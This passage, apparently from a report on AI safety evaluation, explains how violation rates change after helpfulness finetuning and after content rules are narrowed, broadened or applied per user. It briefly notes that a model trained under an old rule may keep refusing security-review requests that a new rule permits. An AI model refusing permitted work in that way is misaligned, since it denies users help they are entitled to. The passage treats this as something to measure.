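Persistence is a share of the gap between two trained models, so even when it is high, rare violations can become many times more common. Suppose the violation rate is 0.1% after safety training alone and 50% after helpfulness training alone. If 84% of the difference persists, the rate after safety training followed by helpfulness training is about 8%. That is 80 times the rate after safety training alone, and a developer with a target of 1% would consider it a failure. This isn't an estimate for Plaut's models, because ToolEmu's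 scores aren't violation rates.

The training methods also differed. Plaut used only DPO and trained only a small set of added weights, while many of the earlier experiments trained models to copy example answers. The penalty for moving away from the safe model probably isn't the whole explanation, because Plaut applied the same penalty during the safety training, which changed the models much more.

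A developer can correct its forecast after finetuning by measuring again, as long as it can still test the model. A company that hosts its customers' finetuned versions can run the original tests on each one. If people finetune an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer can't test those versions, so before release it needs to measure how much the violation rate rises when it finetunes the model on harmless data like its customers'. It should base this test on the prohibited content itself, since Plaut's results suggest that one kind of safe behaviour may last much longer than another.

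### When the content rule changes

If the developer changes what counts as a violation, a rate can become wrong even though the model and its users stay the same. For example, Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5.1 block mostly the same risky cybersecurity exchanges as its safeguards for Fable 5, but they allow everyone to search source code for vulnerabilities.

Suppose a helpful-only model answers 1,000 cybersecurity requests, and 300 of the answers break the old rule. If 200 of those only find flaws in source code, which the new rule allows, then 100 violations remain. The unconstrained rate falls from 30% to 10%, even though the model is just as likely to write the same text as before.

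A developer who kept the answers can recalculate this rate by grading them again under the new rule, without running the model. Updating the constrained rate takes more work, because a model trained under the old rule may still refuse to look for flaws in source code, which the new rule allows. The developer has to retrain the model and then measure both its violations and its refusals of permitted requests.

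Broadening a rule is harder to deal with than narrowing it, because the old test may contain no requests for the newly prohibited content. If a company bans detailed advice on evading a new kind of identity check, regrading answers about ransomware won't show how often the model gives that advice. The developer has to write new requests and measure both rates from scratch. It also has to repeat the boundary measurements, such as annotator agreement and false alarms on near misses, for the new rule.

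Some models now apply different rules to different users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse a broader range of content with both harmful and legitimate uses for users flagged as potentially high risk. The same answer can be a violation for one user and permitted for another. A single violation rate for the whole model would mix the two rules, so the developer needs to measure flagged users and everyone else separately.
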